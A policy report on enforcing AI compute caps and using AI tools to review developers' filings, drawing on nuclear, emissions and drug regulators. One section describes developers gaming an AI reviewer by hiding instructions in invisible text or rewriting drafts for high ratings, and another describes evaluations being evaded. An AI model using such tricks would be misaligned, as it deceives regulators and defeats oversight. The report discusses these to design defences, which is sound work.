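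After instruments are installed, people have to maintain them and review what they record. In 2023 the IAEA maintained 1,376 cameras and verified 26,000 seals. Reviewing footage of fuel casks at CANDU stations takes inspectors so much time that researchers have trained image-recognition software to detect the casks' movements.

Monitoring with instruments depends on the host country's consent. Iran announced in June 2025 that it had ended cooperation with the IAEA, and it removed monitoring devices, according to Georgia Tech. The IAEA could tell from the missing signal that something had changed, but not what Iran did next.

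### The cars that recognised a test

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling about 480,000 diesel cars in the United States with software designed to cheat on emissions tests. In the official test, a car's wheels turn on rollers in a laboratory while the driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software detected these conditions from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The car used its full emissions controls during a test but reduced them on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

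The laboratory instruments were accurate. They measured the right gas from the right cars, but under conditions that the manufacturer could predict.

Independent road tests exposed the difference. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned a team at West Virginia University, which fitted three diesel cars with portable analysers in 2013. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met it in the California air regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, stayed within the limit on most routes, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation.

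Regulators still took about 16 months after these results were published to accuse Volkswagen. The company first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's engineers tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. Although a small team could run the road tests with a few cars, the investigation needed persistent engineers and an agency with the power to withhold approval. A week after making the case public, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions closer to normal driving.

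An AI developer could exploit predictable checks in the same way. This is another reason for a regulator to choose samples unpredictably and take a second measurement with equipment the operator does not control.

### Which conditions hold for AI compute

The table sets out the conditions that helped instruments do an inspector's work, with a case where each was missing or weak.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing or weak | AI compute |
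|---|---|---|---|
| The instrument measures what the law limits | Acid Rain monitors measure gas in the smokestack | Volkswagen's laboratory test stood in for driving on roads | Partly: meters can measure power, but the regulator has to infer FLOP |
| Calibration against a known reference | Power companies test monitors daily | The EPA could not vouch for the reference gases in 2009 | Possible, but no regulator has approved reference jobs |
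| Automatic penalties | A fixed charge for every excess ton | Volkswagen's case took a long investigation | Suitable for missing records, but not enough for a run over the cap |
| Site access | Canada's reactors | Iran in 2025 | Available for licensed domestic sites, but not for smuggled chips |
| Independent checks | Road tests of Volkswagen's cars | Very few field audits in the Acid Rain Program | Re-runs and power probes exist as prototypes |
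| A complete list of sites | Large power stations are hard to hide | Secret nuclear activities in Iraq and North Korea, found in the early 1990s | Partly: large data centres are visible, but chips can move |

The first condition causes the most trouble, because no sensor counts FLOP and electricity use is only a rough guide to it. Legislators could avoid part of the problem by writing the cap in chip-hours, weighted by each chip's peak speed. A regulator could check chip-hours with a registry and evidence of when the chips were on. But developers who used their chips more efficiently could do more training under the same cap, so the regulator would have to revise the cap from time to time.

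The Acid Rain Program's treatment of missing data would also be worth copying. A regulator could assume that all unexplained compute ran at peak speed and add it to the developer's largest declared run. In the earlier example of a data centre with 20,000 chips, about 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP was unexplained. If the developer's largest declared run was 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the regulator would count it as 1.1 × 10^25, which is over a cap of 10^25. The developer would then have a strong reason to prove that its chips had been idle, which would spare the regulator's engineers from having to prove that the chips were in use. Honest developers would need good records of idle time, which some do not keep today, so the rule should start with a trial period.

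Calibration looks easier. A regulator could have an operator run a job with a known number of operations, then compare that number with what the meters and software report. It would have to repeat this on different chips, with different kinds of work and on different days. Someone would also have to keep operators from recognising the reference jobs.

Automatic penalties would not work as well for AI. If a power station emits a ton too much, the EPA can cancel an allowance, which lowers later emissions by a ton. But a developer that exceeds a compute cap has a model it can copy and use, and a smaller training run next year does not undo that. The regulator would need the power to order the developer to stop using the model, and the developer would probably challenge the order. Fixed charges could still work for late reports and broken meters, which would leave investigators more time for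 serious cases.

For these reasons, 70 generating units per employee is not a sensible target for data centres, but it does suggest that a compute cap with simple rules could need far fewer people than a licensing regime. The EPA kept its staff small partly by letting companies decide how to comply, whereas a licensing agency has to judge each developer's plans before approving them. Drug and nuclear-power regulators, which have begun using AI tools to help review applications, are better comparisons for that work.

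## Reviewing developers' filings with AI tools

Most of the evidence a licensing agency must judge will arrive as text. Some of it may be a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Other industries have used safety cases for decades. The one for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025).

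Frontier AI companies' safety frameworks are much shorter, but assessing them still takes a long time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria. The frameworks came to more than 100 pages, which one person could read in a few days, but the researchers wrote over 100,000 words to explain their 780 scores. Two other researchers then reviewed all the scores. If each score took 15 minutes, the scoring alone would take one person 195 hours, or about 24 working days. To save much of this work, a tool would have to help staff find the relevant passages and compare them with the criteria, not only summarise the frameworks.

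### Six steps from filing to decision

The table divides a review into six steps and marks how well each suits automation.

| Step | What a tool can do | Suited to automation? | What staff still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check completeness | Compare the filing with a list of required items | Yes | Decide whether to accept a reason for leaving something out |
| Extract claims | List each commitment, test result and date, with the passage it came from | Yes, if a program confirms that every quoted passage exists | Look for claims the tool missed |
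| Match claims to legal requirements | Pair each claim with the rule it should satisfy | Partly | Interpret vague rules and vague promises |
| Compare with earlier filings and compute records | Find dropped commitments and figures that disagree | Yes, if the records use the same names and units | Find out whether a difference has an innocent cause |
| Draft questions | Write a question about each gap or contradiction | Yes, as a draft | Remove pointless questions and decide which matter most |
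| Pass judgments to a named official | Send the open issues and the evidence to the right person | Only the sending | Decide, sign the decision and give reasons |

Companies have already made changes that the comparison step would catch. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their frameworks without publishing a log of the changes. xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework. It also released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the document in which developers usually report test results), although it had promised to share its evaluations. Software that compared each new document with the previous version, and each release with the developer's relevant promises, could find such changes and omissions within minutes.

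Matching claims to legal requirements is harder because both can be vague. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development. A program can easily find these phrases, but a lawyer has to decide whether a promise to pause "as appropriate" satisfies the law. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law is also unclear about what counts as breaking a framework.

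The last step needs a named official because somebody has to defend the decision if the developer appeals. That person should record which evidence they read and give reasons in their own words. Otherwise, the agency's witness in court may only be able to say that the software found no problems.

### A missing test and a misleading one

Suppose a fictional developer applies for permission to release a model called Heron 2. Its safety framework promises to test every new model for three dangers: helping with cyberattacks, helping to make biological weapons, and escaping human control. The filing reads:

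> We trained Heron 2 with 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. In our cyberattack evaluation, it completed 4 of 40 tasks, below our limit of 20. In our biology evaluation, it answered 31 of 100 questions correctly, below our limit of 50. Heron 2 therefore needs no additional safeguards.

A review tool compares the filing with the framework and finds no test of whether the model could escape human control. It also finds that the regulator's compute ledger lists 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP for the training run, and that the previous model, Heron 1, answered 44 of the biology questions correctly. The tool drafts three questions asking for the missing test, an explanation of the extra compute, and the reason the newer model did worse at biology.

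The tool marks the biology evaluation itself as passed, because 31 is less than 50. But the developer explains in its reply that Heron 2 refused to answer 40 of the questions, and that it counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The model got 52 percent of the other 60 questions right. Anyone who found a way around the refusals might get much more help from the model than one would expect from the score.

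A better tool might have flagged the issue of refusals at the start, but it still could not have established that the evaluation was adequate. An official would have to decide whether 100 written questions can measure how much a model would help someone in a laboratory, and whether 50 was a sensible limit. The filing contains no evidence about either, so an AI model would have no basis for a confident verdict.

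Human reviewers face the same problem when they have only the documents. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was. They point out that a company could score well on their criteria even if its threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model before release. A regulator could fully automate this kind of scoring and still not know whether a developer's safeguards worked.

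### How closely models agree with experts

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can judge compliance with the EU's AI Act. They used a model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems that the Act treats as high-risk, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Three legal experts rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely to comply). Ten models then rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with the experts' median rating for each excerpt.

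Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best performers, came within one point of the experts' ratings on 113 of the 120 excerpts, with an average error of just under half a point. OpenAI's o3 mini was much more lenient, rating 65 excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2 lower. Leniency is the worse error for a regulator, because an official will probably recheck a filing the tool has flagged but may never open one it has passed. When the researchers told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but did worse on every other measure of agreement.

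The experts often disagreed with each other too. Their agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The three experts rated one credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5, where 1 means very unlikely to comply. A model that answered 5 would have scored perfectly against the median of 5, despite one expert's serious doubt. A regulator would want to know about that doubt before the case reached a court.

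Real filings are also harder to assess than these excerpts, each of which covered a single article of the law. The researchers' interviews with compliance professionals suggested that a real assessment often involves a long conversation between lawyers, engineers and regulators. The models date from 2025. Newer ones may well do better, but an agency would still have to test them on the filings it receives.

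A model's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) had a model score how closely AI safety policy documents matched on topics such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The model's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 1 to 2 points on a 5-point scale, though the humans mostly agreed with each other. The paper recommends using the system to draft summaries and point out possible differences for people to review.

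For safety cases, Yu and colleagues tested four models on four criteria taken from an existing standard, which lists them from easiest to hardest:

1. Can a reader trace each claim to its evidence?
2. Is the structure sound, with no circular arguments or unsupported claims?
3. Is the argument complete and unambiguous?
4. Is the argument convincing, and what would defeat it?

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 wrote the best reviews of cases from healthcare, car making and computing. But the models sometimes invented things or made comments too general to be useful, and the researchers concluded that they could not yet replace human reviewers. The researchers scored the reviews on whether they were coherent, useful and informative. Those scores don't show how often a model would accept the case for a dangerous system. A regulator could sensibly use such a tool to find circular arguments and claims without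 evidence, but it would still need its best experts for the fourth criterion, which requires the most knowledge of the system.

Two studies of other expert work suggest where automated grading is likely to fail. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) found that models fell short of human experts across five datasets in three specialist fields. Letting several models discuss an answer improved accuracy, but not enough for the paper to recommend them as a direct replacement for human experts. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), trained graders found 96 percent of a model's grades for business-school cases acceptable or mainly acceptable. The one unacceptable grade was for a case on which the human graders' scores ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

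An agency could therefore have several officials grade the same sample of filings before it buys a tool. The grades they agree on would be a reliable standard for testing the tool. The agency needs clearer rules before it can test the tool on filings where the officials disagree, because nobody can say whether the tool's answer is right.

### SimplifAI at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has built SimplifAI, a generative AI tool for its staff. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes how staff use it when a company applies to run a reactor at higher power. These reviews cover about 120 technical areas and involve 17 branches of the agency. The NRC aims to finish each one in less than 12 months.

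Project managers use SimplifAI to summarise an application, check whether it contains the required elements and prepare for the first meeting. They can also ask it to sort the application's sections into three groups under the NRC's guidance on graded reviews and give a reason for each choice. Nakanishi describes the tool as useful for routine administrative tasks, but sorting can affect safety if it determines how closely engineers examine each section. An official should check those choices more carefully than a summary.

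A second version helps technical reviewers compare an application with precedents, check it against the NRC's past questions and fill in templates. Staff were testing its prompts on current applications. This version relies on a large archive of earlier applications, questions and safety evaluations. An AI regulator would not have such an archive in its first years, so its tool could still check for missing items but would have few precedents to search.

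The NRC's main lessons were to choose specific uses, vet the prompts, manage expectations and keep a person involved. The NRC also found that the tool works best when staff have carefully selected and prepared the documents it searches. This preparation is new work, and it continues as long as the rules and precedents keep changing.

Nakanishi gives no figure for hours saved. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, a web page last updated in December 2025, gives figures only for changes to the review process and lists the AI projects separately.

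| Change | Saving | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing environmental information from one Kairos test reactor when reviewing the next | Second review took 43% less resources than estimated | Result of one review, which may have had other causes |
| New method of estimating environmental reviews for licence renewals | About 30% | Reduction in the estimate |
| One general environmental statement for new reactors | Up to 40% of staff effort, or about 6,000 hours per application | Forecast, if the NRC adopts the rule |
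| AI tool to help review an application for a uranium enrichment plant | None given | Pilot project |
| Microsoft Copilot to find precedents and compare documents | None given | In use |

The environmental statement alone could save 3.75 staff-years per application by letting the NRC answer common questions once. An AI regulator could similarly approve a standard set of evaluations, so its staff would not have to assess a new test design in every filing.

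Faster reviews do not necessarily need fewer people. The NRC finished its safety review of TerraPower's Wyoming reactor in 18 months instead of the planned 27, a third less time, but used only 11 percent fewer resources than it had estimated. To show that AI reduces staffing, evidence from the NRC would have to separate the effect of AI from that of the other reforms, and count staff hours saved rather than months.

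### A licence chapter in one day

The clearest time saving so far has been for applicants. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Everstar's AI tool Gordian had written a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in one day, which would normally take a team four to six weeks. Gordian converted an existing safety analysis into the format the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires and listed missing information.

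An expert then checked the chapter and, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), considered it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The one-day figure covers generating the text, and neither account gives the time spent on checking or the time needed to make the chapter ready for submission. The department said the tool needed to get better at distinguishing a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating range. An AI developer's filing could contain a similar mistake if a tool confused the level at which the developer must add safeguards with the level the developer expects a model to reach.

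A regulator would not save any of those four to six weeks. If a reviewer can examine 40 pages a day, a 208-page chapter takes just over five days, however quickly the applicant wrote it. If faster drafting leads applicants to send twice as much supporting text, the regulator's tools would have to double its staff's speed to keep up. Page limits and standard forms would help, and so would a rule that a named person at the company must vouch for every claim. Drafting tools could also reduce the regulator's work by finding gaps before submission, which should mean fewer rounds of questions.

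The Department of Energy's team plans a reviewing agent that would check AI-written documents against NRC guidance before the applicant submits them. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, goes further, proposing that AI agents handle routine exchanges between the applicant and the regulator. He estimates that this would shorten a review by 65 percent and save up to 77 percent of the labour. These are projections for a system that neither industry nor government has adopted.

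Dave's case rests on an analysis of more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor reviews, in which 95 percent of the exchanges raised no issue that would have blocked approval. This suggests that much of the correspondence could be faster. But reviewers often learn that a question was harmless only after reading the answer. To save most of the labour safely, the agents would have to recognise the other 5 percent of exchanges in advance and send them to a person.

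### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, launched an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. The agency said at the time that it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans, shorten scientific evaluations and choose which sites to inspect first.

Staff soon gave journalists a different account. Three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). One warned that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable". A reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'* had stopped using Elsa for letters that cited FDA guidance, because it made up guidance documents. One made-up document was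 so believable that it created extra work for colleagues, who searched the agency's network for it.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told Engadget that CNN had taken information out of context and relied partly on people who had never used the current version of Elsa. The department told NOTUS that the tool had "markedly improved efficiencies across multiple job functions". The FDA's commissioner said that use was voluntary and that most staff were using Elsa to organise information, for example by finding studies and summarising meetings. If so, Elsa was helping with supporting tasks in drug reviews rather than with the central scientific judgment.

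Elsa has changed a great deal since then. It first ran on Anthropic's Claude, and the FDA later switched to Google's Gemini (an AI regulator using such models would be relying on companies it regulates). In May 2026 the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 along with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 separate data systems. Staff can now search the agency's records through Elsa instead of uploading documents to each chat, which could save a lot of time for reviewers who had to look up a device's history in several databases. Because of these changes, the complaints from 2025 may not apply to the current version, and any test of the old system needs repeating.

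Wider access also makes mistakes more serious. Athni (2026) warns in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that an error in finding or summarising records could now spread through the whole review, and that correcting it could lengthen the review. The government also dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some, so the agency may not always have enough people to check what Elsa produces.

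When the FDA announced version 4.0, it did not say how many hours the tool saves or how often it makes mistakes. It did promise that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". If they verified everything, they would repeat much of the work, and the tool would save little time. All these accounts come from the agency, its parent department or its employees, so none is an independent evaluation. A useful evaluation would give similar applications to reviewers with and without Elsa, then have outside experts count the hours and mistakes in both groups.

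### Rules that wait for automation

The tools so far help people follow or enforce existing rules. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) suggest writing new rules around what AI can do. They expect future AI systems to perform many of the tasks that AI laws require, such as running safety evaluations, watching for incidents and filing reports. They call this automated compliance. The idea appeals to people who disagree about regulation, including O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of that debate.

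Their most original proposal is the automatability trigger, a clause that delays a law until software can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, the weights of any model that would greatly help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found an automated test that met conditions such as these:

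- It wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of harmless models.
- It misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones.
- It costs no more than $10,000 per model and is available to every company on fair terms.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily review.

The numbers are illustrative. A trigger like this would limit costs for both small and large companies, and would give software firms a reason to build the test. The danger is that models that can help someone make a pathogen could exist before the test does, which would leave the law suspended when the public most needed it. O'Keefe and Frazier accept this risk, and say that the choice depends on whether lawmakers worry more about regulating too early or too late.

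Checking that the conditions have been met would take the regulator a lot of work. To be 95 percent confident that a test misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, officials would have to try it on 299 models known to be dangerous and see no misses. They would struggle to find that many and might have to create some.

Even a test that met the conditions would leave work for staff. Suppose companies submitted 500 models a year, of which 5 were dangerous. The test would probably catch all 5, but it could also flag about 5 of the 495 harmless ones. Officials would then have to investigate 10 cases carefully, half of them false alarms.

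O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that use approved compliance software properly, perhaps with fewer inspections. Fewer inspections would save the regulator time, but they would also make an undetected flaw in the software more dangerous. Companies would lose the reward if they gave the software false information or manipulated it, so somebody would still have to check for that.

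One proposal is for regulators to use AI too. A company's system could query the agency's system about whether a plan was legal and get an answer almost at once, and no official would see the company's secrets unless a dispute arose. This could remove a lot of routine correspondence, but the agency would first have to decide whether a wrong answer would bind it.

No matter how capable the software became, certain kinds of red-teaming would still need people, and developers would still have to wait as long as the law required, such as six months before releasing a model's weights.

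### Errors that sound right

A review tool can invent a source, as Elsa did, or misread a real one. Invented sources are easier to catch, because an ordinary program can check that each cited document exists and contains the quoted words. That check doesn't show whether the tool read the passage correctly. In the Heron 2 filing, for example, a tool could quote the biology score accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

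An agency can find such errors by planting defects in realistic filings and counting how many the tool misses. If the tool catches all 59 representative planted defects, the agency can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of defects like them. The set should include subtle problems, such as a test run on the wrong version of a model, as well as obvious ones, such as missing pages. The agency should also test the tool on sound filings, because a tool that flags everything would catch every defect but save no time.

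Planted defects only test for mistakes that somebody thought of, so officials should also read in full a random sample of the real filings that the tool passed. The agency would need to repeat both tests whenever it changed the model or the prompts.

### Filings written for the tool

A developer could learn what the reviewing model rates highly and write its filing to match. Marino and colleagues name this risk but do not test it. A crude method would be to hide an instruction to the model in text that a person cannot see. More subtly, a developer could run drafts through a similar model and rewrite them until they got a high rating, without changing its safety practices.

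It is hard to forbid dishonest developers from testing their drafts against an AI checker, because honest developers would do nearly the same thing. A company that runs its draft through a checker and then adds a missing evaluation has improved its filing. If the regulator gives everyone access to approved software, as O'Keefe and Frazier propose, it helps honest companies comply but also lets dishonest ones practise getting misleading filings past the checker.

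The agency can test for the problem by taking a filing with a known defect and asking a separate team to rewrite it for the highest possible rating without changing the facts. If the rating rises, it depends partly on style. The team should also try hidden text and flattering summaries. The agency could then remove hidden text before review, score only extracted facts, and check some filings with a second model that developers have not been able to practise on. These steps would not catch a well-written report of an evaluation that never took place. To catch that, officials would need the original test records or a chance to repeat the test.

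### Officials who stop checking

An official who has seen a tool give 200 correct answers may not look closely at the next one. Athni also worries that reviewers who rarely work with the original evidence will gradually lose the ability to judge it. They would then be bad at catching the tool's mistakes, even if they had time to look for them.

A "human in the loop," which agencies often cite as protection, may receive the tool's output without checking it. An agency can test for this by inserting a false finding into some of the tool's reports and seeing whether the official notices. This is a better test than counting how often officials overrule the tool, because a low count could mean either that the tool is excellent or that nobody is reading its reports. For Heron 2, the altered report might state that the developer had run all three promised evaluations. Someone independent would have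 to track the altered reports and correct them before the agency issued any decision.

The agency should run this test regularly, since officials' attention is likely to fade. If they caught 18 of 20 false findings in the first month and 11 of 20 a year later, the agency would know that its human check had weakened, even if the software had not changed. The agency could also have officials review one filing in ten without the tool, to maintain their skills and provide a baseline for comparison. If the tool halved review time, this would reduce the overall time saved from 50 to 45 percent.

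## Keeping the tools trustworthy

An agency can test whether its officials still check the software's output, but it must also decide who controls the software. NVIDIA designs most of the chips a regulator would want to track, certifies that they are genuine and runs the service that checks them. Companies that submit filings also make the strongest AI models for reading them. The table lists four decisions an agency should make before it relies on such tools.

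| Decision | Main options | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds signing keys and approves firmware | The vendor, the state, or several parties jointly | Joint control slows urgent fixes | More certificates than chips, or approvals within minutes of every release |
| Who runs the verifier | The vendor, the regulator, or a certified third party | Engineers to run it, or staff to supervise whoever does | Deliberately planted faults never reach the regulator |
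| Which AI model reads filings | A regulated company's model, a model the agency runs itself, or two from different suppliers | A weaker model, or paying for two reviews | Ratings change when only the wording or the company's name has changed |
| What to do when a tool fails | Accept weaker evidence for a time, pause some activities, or inspect by hand | Spare staff and regular practice | Nobody has worked without the tool in the past year |

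### A vendor that checks its own customers

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool would help BIS verify exports of the company's own products. NVIDIA knows the hardware better than anyone, and it has good reason to make the tool work because smuggling has caused it serious political trouble. But it also earns money from every sale. If it reported that a customer was diverting chips, it could lose the customer and face questions about its own earlier checks.

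Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chips NVIDIA said it had counted, shows why this matters. It bought billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips, and it denies wrongdoing in the smuggling investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* and MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarise the US government's account, which the Commerce and Justice departments published in November 2026:

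- **2024:** Commerce opened an investigation after its monitoring systems picked up suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** Commerce asked NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents inspected a Megaspeed site with the Singaporean authorities, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

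The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed. The Justice Department has sent NVIDIA subpoenas but regards it as a witness, not a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 why NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed. NVIDIA employees had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion, but some equipment was still in boxes. NVIDIA's top lawyer halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. Huang said NVIDIA later "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, but he was referring to deployed chips. Chips still in boxes aren't deployed, and a location check can't locate them. The most useful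 warning sign came from NVIDIA's request to inspect the boxes.

Huang could not say when NVIDIA had told Commerce that it was stopping sales. In November 2025, five months after the "no sell" decision, he had said in an interview that the company had found "no diversion" to China. When senators asked him about this at the hearing, he replied that NVIDIA's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He may have been sincere both times, since a company can stop selling to a customer on suspicion without having found proof, but a regulator would want to hear about the suspicion.

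The "no sell" list may not have stopped the chips. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received large shipments for another eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports a similar finding by Bloomberg. The chips may have come from NVIDIA or through other firms. NVIDIA says Commerce had given permission. If so, the vendor's warning reached the government but made little difference. If the chips came through resellers, NVIDIA's own sales records might not have shown where they went.

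BIS could fix part of this by requiring vendors to notify it within, say, two working days whenever they refuse a customer over possible diversion or a customer refuses an inspection. The rule would need no new technology, but someone at BIS would have to read the notices and act on them.

The bureau also needs to know whom to contact at NVIDIA about export compliance. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that in two closed-door interviews, Huang named the company's top lawyer, Tim Teter, as the person really in charge of it, and Teter then said it wasn't him, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Huang's written testimony describes a global compliance team and a new chief compliance officer. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional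 appearance* reports that NVIDIA first said this officer would report to a board committee, then said a week later that it would be both the board and Huang. A regulator that relies on a vendor's data should require the vendor to name a person who is responsible for its accuracy and has the right to contact the regulator without asking the chief executive.

### Who runs the verifier

Fleet Intelligence sends its readings to NVIDIA's cloud service, but it isn't clear who can see them there. TechCrunch, quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, reports that the tool "does not provide data directly to Nvidia and cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". Both could be true if the readings go into a private customer account on NVIDIA's servers. BIS should find out who can read the records, who can delete them and how long they last.

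BIS might not get the data under the Chip Security Act. According to CAIS Action Fund, companies would receive the location reports and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CAIS Action Fund presents this as reassurance about government surveillance. The arrangement does protect customers' privacy, but it also lets vendors decide which evidence is credible. The same page quotes David Sacks, whom it calls the White House AI czar, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". If he is right, BIS should not rely on those companies to decide what to report.

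The regulator could check chip locations without taking a live feed of all the data or relying on what the vendor passes on. Each operator could send the regulator a hash of its signed location reports every day, and the regulator would then demand the full reports for a random sample of days and chips. Neither the operator nor the vendor could alter a report afterwards without changing the hash, and the regulator would see only a small part of the data. It could check the signatures itself with the vendor's public certificates instead of accepting the vendor's verdict.

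An agency can also test a vendor as a shop tests its staff with mystery customers. It could buy ten servers through ordinary channels, register them at one address and run them in another country that the licence does not allow. If the vendor failed to report one case in five, the chance that it would report all ten is:

0.8^10 ≈ 11 percent

The test would therefore expose the weakness about 89 percent of the time. It needs buyers, premises and patience, but hardly any machine-learning expertise.

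A regulator that runs the verifier itself gains independence but needs engineers on call in case the service fails. A certified third party could supply them, though it might want to stay on good terms with NVIDIA to get technical help. A sensible compromise is for the vendor or a contractor to run the daily service while the agency keeps a working copy to check samples and resolve disputes.

### Splitting the keys

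Chip makers use one signing key to certify that a chip is genuine and another to approve the firmware it runs. Anyone who stole the certification key could pass off a fake chip as genuine. With the firmware key, a thief could write firmware that reported whatever they liked, and chips would accept it.

If the vendor alone holds the keys used to approve firmware, it can release security fixes quickly, but the regulator has to trust it not to approve firmware that weakens the checks. If the state holds the keys, it can block such firmware, but foreign customers may fear that the state will add spying features. The state would also have to find people who understand the firmware.

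Several parties can share a key so that no one of them can use it alone. In a two-of-three arrangement, any two holders can sign together. The holders might be the vendor, the regulator and an independent laboratory. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, and is unavailable on 5 percent of days. If these events are independent, the chance that they happen to at least two of the three holders is:

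3p²(1 − p) + p³

where *p* is 0.02 for theft and 0.05 for absence.

| Who must sign | Chance a thief can sign within a year | Chance nobody can sign on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 14% |

Requiring two of three holders, rather than relying on one, reduces the risk of both theft and delays to urgent fixes. Requiring all three protects best against theft, but an urgent fix would often have to wait. The figures are invented, and the exact numbers matter less than the holders' independence. If all three kept their shares in the same brand of device, one flaw in it could expose every share.

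Signing a firmware release takes minutes, but reviewing it first takes much longer. If two engineers needed three weeks to examine each of four releases a year, the work would take 120 staff-days a year, or 0.6 staff-years, for every generation of chips. Without that review, the second signature protects against a stolen signing key but not against a bad update. A clerk can do a simpler check by comparing the number of chips with certificates in the vendor's log to the number its factories made. If the log shows certificates for 500,100 chips and the factories made 500,000, the extra 100 need an explanation.

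The law should also settle whether the regulator can order a vendor to sign something. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple give it access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone, and Apple went to court. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) points out that the question stayed open because the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the hearing. A chip regulator that left the same question open might have to settle it during an emergency.

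### China's questions about backdoors

The Chinese government has already asked what else a chip's tracking feature might do. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in its H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and to submit evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claimed that US experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The translated passage gives no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

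The next day, NVIDIA denied having any such feature. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was also aimed at US policymakers. He compared built-in controls to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could obtain a copy of each device's key, and security researchers soon found serious flaws. Reber argued that a kill switch would be another single point of failure and a "gift to hackers and hostile actors".

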